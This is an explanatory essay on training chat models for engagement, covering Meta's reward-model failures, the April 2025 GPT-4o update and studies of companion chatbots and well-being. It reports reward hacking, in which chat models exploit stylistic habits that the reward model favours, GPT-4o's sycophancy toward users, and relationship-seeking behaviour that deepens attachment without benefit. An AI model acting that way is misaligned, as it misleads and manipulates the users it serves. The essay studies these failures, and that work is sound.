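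$$\text{expected quality} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{score}$$

If the variances are equal, a reply that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Optimising harder exaggerates the scores more, but quality still rises. Random error of this kind would therefore explain a smaller gain than expected, but not a loss.

A loss requires errors that grow as the chat model changes, and stylistic habits can easily cause such errors. For example, annotators may have liked replies that ended with a question when only one in five did. The reward model scores one reply at a time, so it keeps rewarding these questions even when nearly every reply has one and users are tired of them. This could happen even if every label was right for the replies that annotators saw.

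Version 12 therefore doesn't show that Meta's labels were bad. Noisy labels make a reward model easier to exploit, but so does having too few labels or training for too long, and Meta didn't vary these separately. The rise in emoji use doesn't show that the labels were bad either, because emoji use also rose sharply in version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%. To isolate label quality, Meta would have to train two reward models on the same number of labels, one set cleaner than the other, then optimise a chat model against each to the same win rate and test both chat models on users.

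Meta now tries to keep win rates below 65% and treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and improved engagement again. The 65% limit is based on a single failure, so 68% might have worked as well. Checking whether the two figures disagree is easier to justify, and it resembles Anthropic's use of a second reward model that was not used in training.

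### Why users' reactions make a risky reward

Chai's results might suggest replacing annotators with users. Meta tried training models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the models for continuing and thumbs-up generally agreed with the preference reward model on which version was better, which is some evidence that annotators' labels track users' behaviour. But their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they may not have detected version 12's failure either.

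Meta kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because it could control what went into them, while users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues found four problems with using reactions directly in reinforcement learning:

- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs-up learns to prefer long answers to clarifying questions.
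- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply.
- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

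For example, suppose users approve of 80% of rated replies in romantic role-play and 40% in image generation, and each use supplies half the data. A model that recognises only the use can predict approval for every role-play reply and disapproval for every image-generation reply, and be right 70% of the time. But it can't choose between two replies to the same message, because both belong to the same use.

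Preference pairs largely avoid the last two problems. Both replies in a pair continue the same conversation, so the topic and the user's earlier mood can't explain why an annotator chose one over the other. Annotators, like users, can still favour flattery, but guidelines can include a rule against rewarding it.

Meta eventually used only the models that predict continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. To select them, Meta generates several replies to a prompt and keeps the best if its score is high enough, then trains the chat model to imitate it. Picking the best of four replies, as Chai's app did, can make any given reply at most four times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because it can push the model in the same direction for hundreds of steps. This may be why Chai could use behavioural labels without the problems Meta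 reports.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI used a similar signal in reinforcement learning. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report a test of the same update without the feedback signal or explain how much of its primary signal came from annotators.

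An A/B test showed that Meta's version 12 had failed, whereas OpenAI's A/B test seemed to show that users liked its new model. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Labels that perfectly predicted users' thumbs-up would have had the same fault. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so annotators who applied them consistently could have been more useful in the cases where they disagreed with users.

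### Answers written to win votes

A company might also ask a language model to judge what users will find engaging. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level.

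To make answers more engaging, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, votes were more strongly associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit logic. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other model-written answers almost perfectly by their intended level of engagement (a correlation of 0.947), but it failed on real answers (−0.073). Four language models that judged real answers directly did little better, with average correlations from −0.127 to 0.182.

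In the study, 100 people also compared AI-written answers with matched real ones. They preferred the AI's answer in 60.4% of comparisons, although they thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. People asked to choose between two answers may favour a style that doesn't win votes on these sites. But nobody posted the AI's answers for real readers to vote on, so the result doesn't show that the annotators were wrong about engagement.

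Votes are also quite different from chat use. A reader votes on an answer written for everyone, while a user of a social chat model decides whether to continue a private conversation. An early answer or a well-known author can also attract votes regardless of quality. The study is a good reason to check a language model's engagingness labels against behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence of how paid annotators judge chat.

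### Whether engagement benefits users

A chat model trained on labels that predicted engagement perfectly could still be bad for its users. Breadth and depth rise whether people return because a conversation helped them or because they have become attached to something that doesn't help.

The best experimental evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to increase or decrease its "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as expressing emotions or disclosing things about itself. In their main trial, they asked 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

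In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 0–100 scale, than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to four points. At that rate it would still be above nine points after five sessions, so a week-long test could easily miss most of the decline. Annotators who see a conversation once are even more likely to miss it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour over time.

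Users' distress at ending the conversations, by contrast, grew over the four weeks, and it grew faster with relationship-seeking versions. The month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, yet people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The main difficulty with using return visits as a measure of benefit is that the wish to come back can grow while enjoyment declines.

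Observational evidence also gives some reason for concern. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using it intensively tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The effects were small. An extra standard deviation of use at the start was associated, through continued use, with about 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being. The survey measured time with other people only at follow-up, so lonely people may have chatted more.

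In the randomised trial reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group wanted more social contact on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Three weeks may be too short to detect effects that develop over a year, but the result counts against assuming that every engaging companion does harm.

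In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it did not aim to hold users' attention and cared more about whether they had done what they came for than about how long they spent. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and said that it had changed how it used feedback after the sycophancy episode. But it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become OpenAI's key measures of success.

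Meta describes its characters as a source of entertainment, social connection and well-being, but Nie and colleagues list no metric for users' well-being. To find out whether more engaging models help users, Meta could keep a randomly chosen group on an older, less engaging version for several months, then ask both that group and other users how they are doing, how much time they spend with other people, and whether they are glad of the time they spent chatting.
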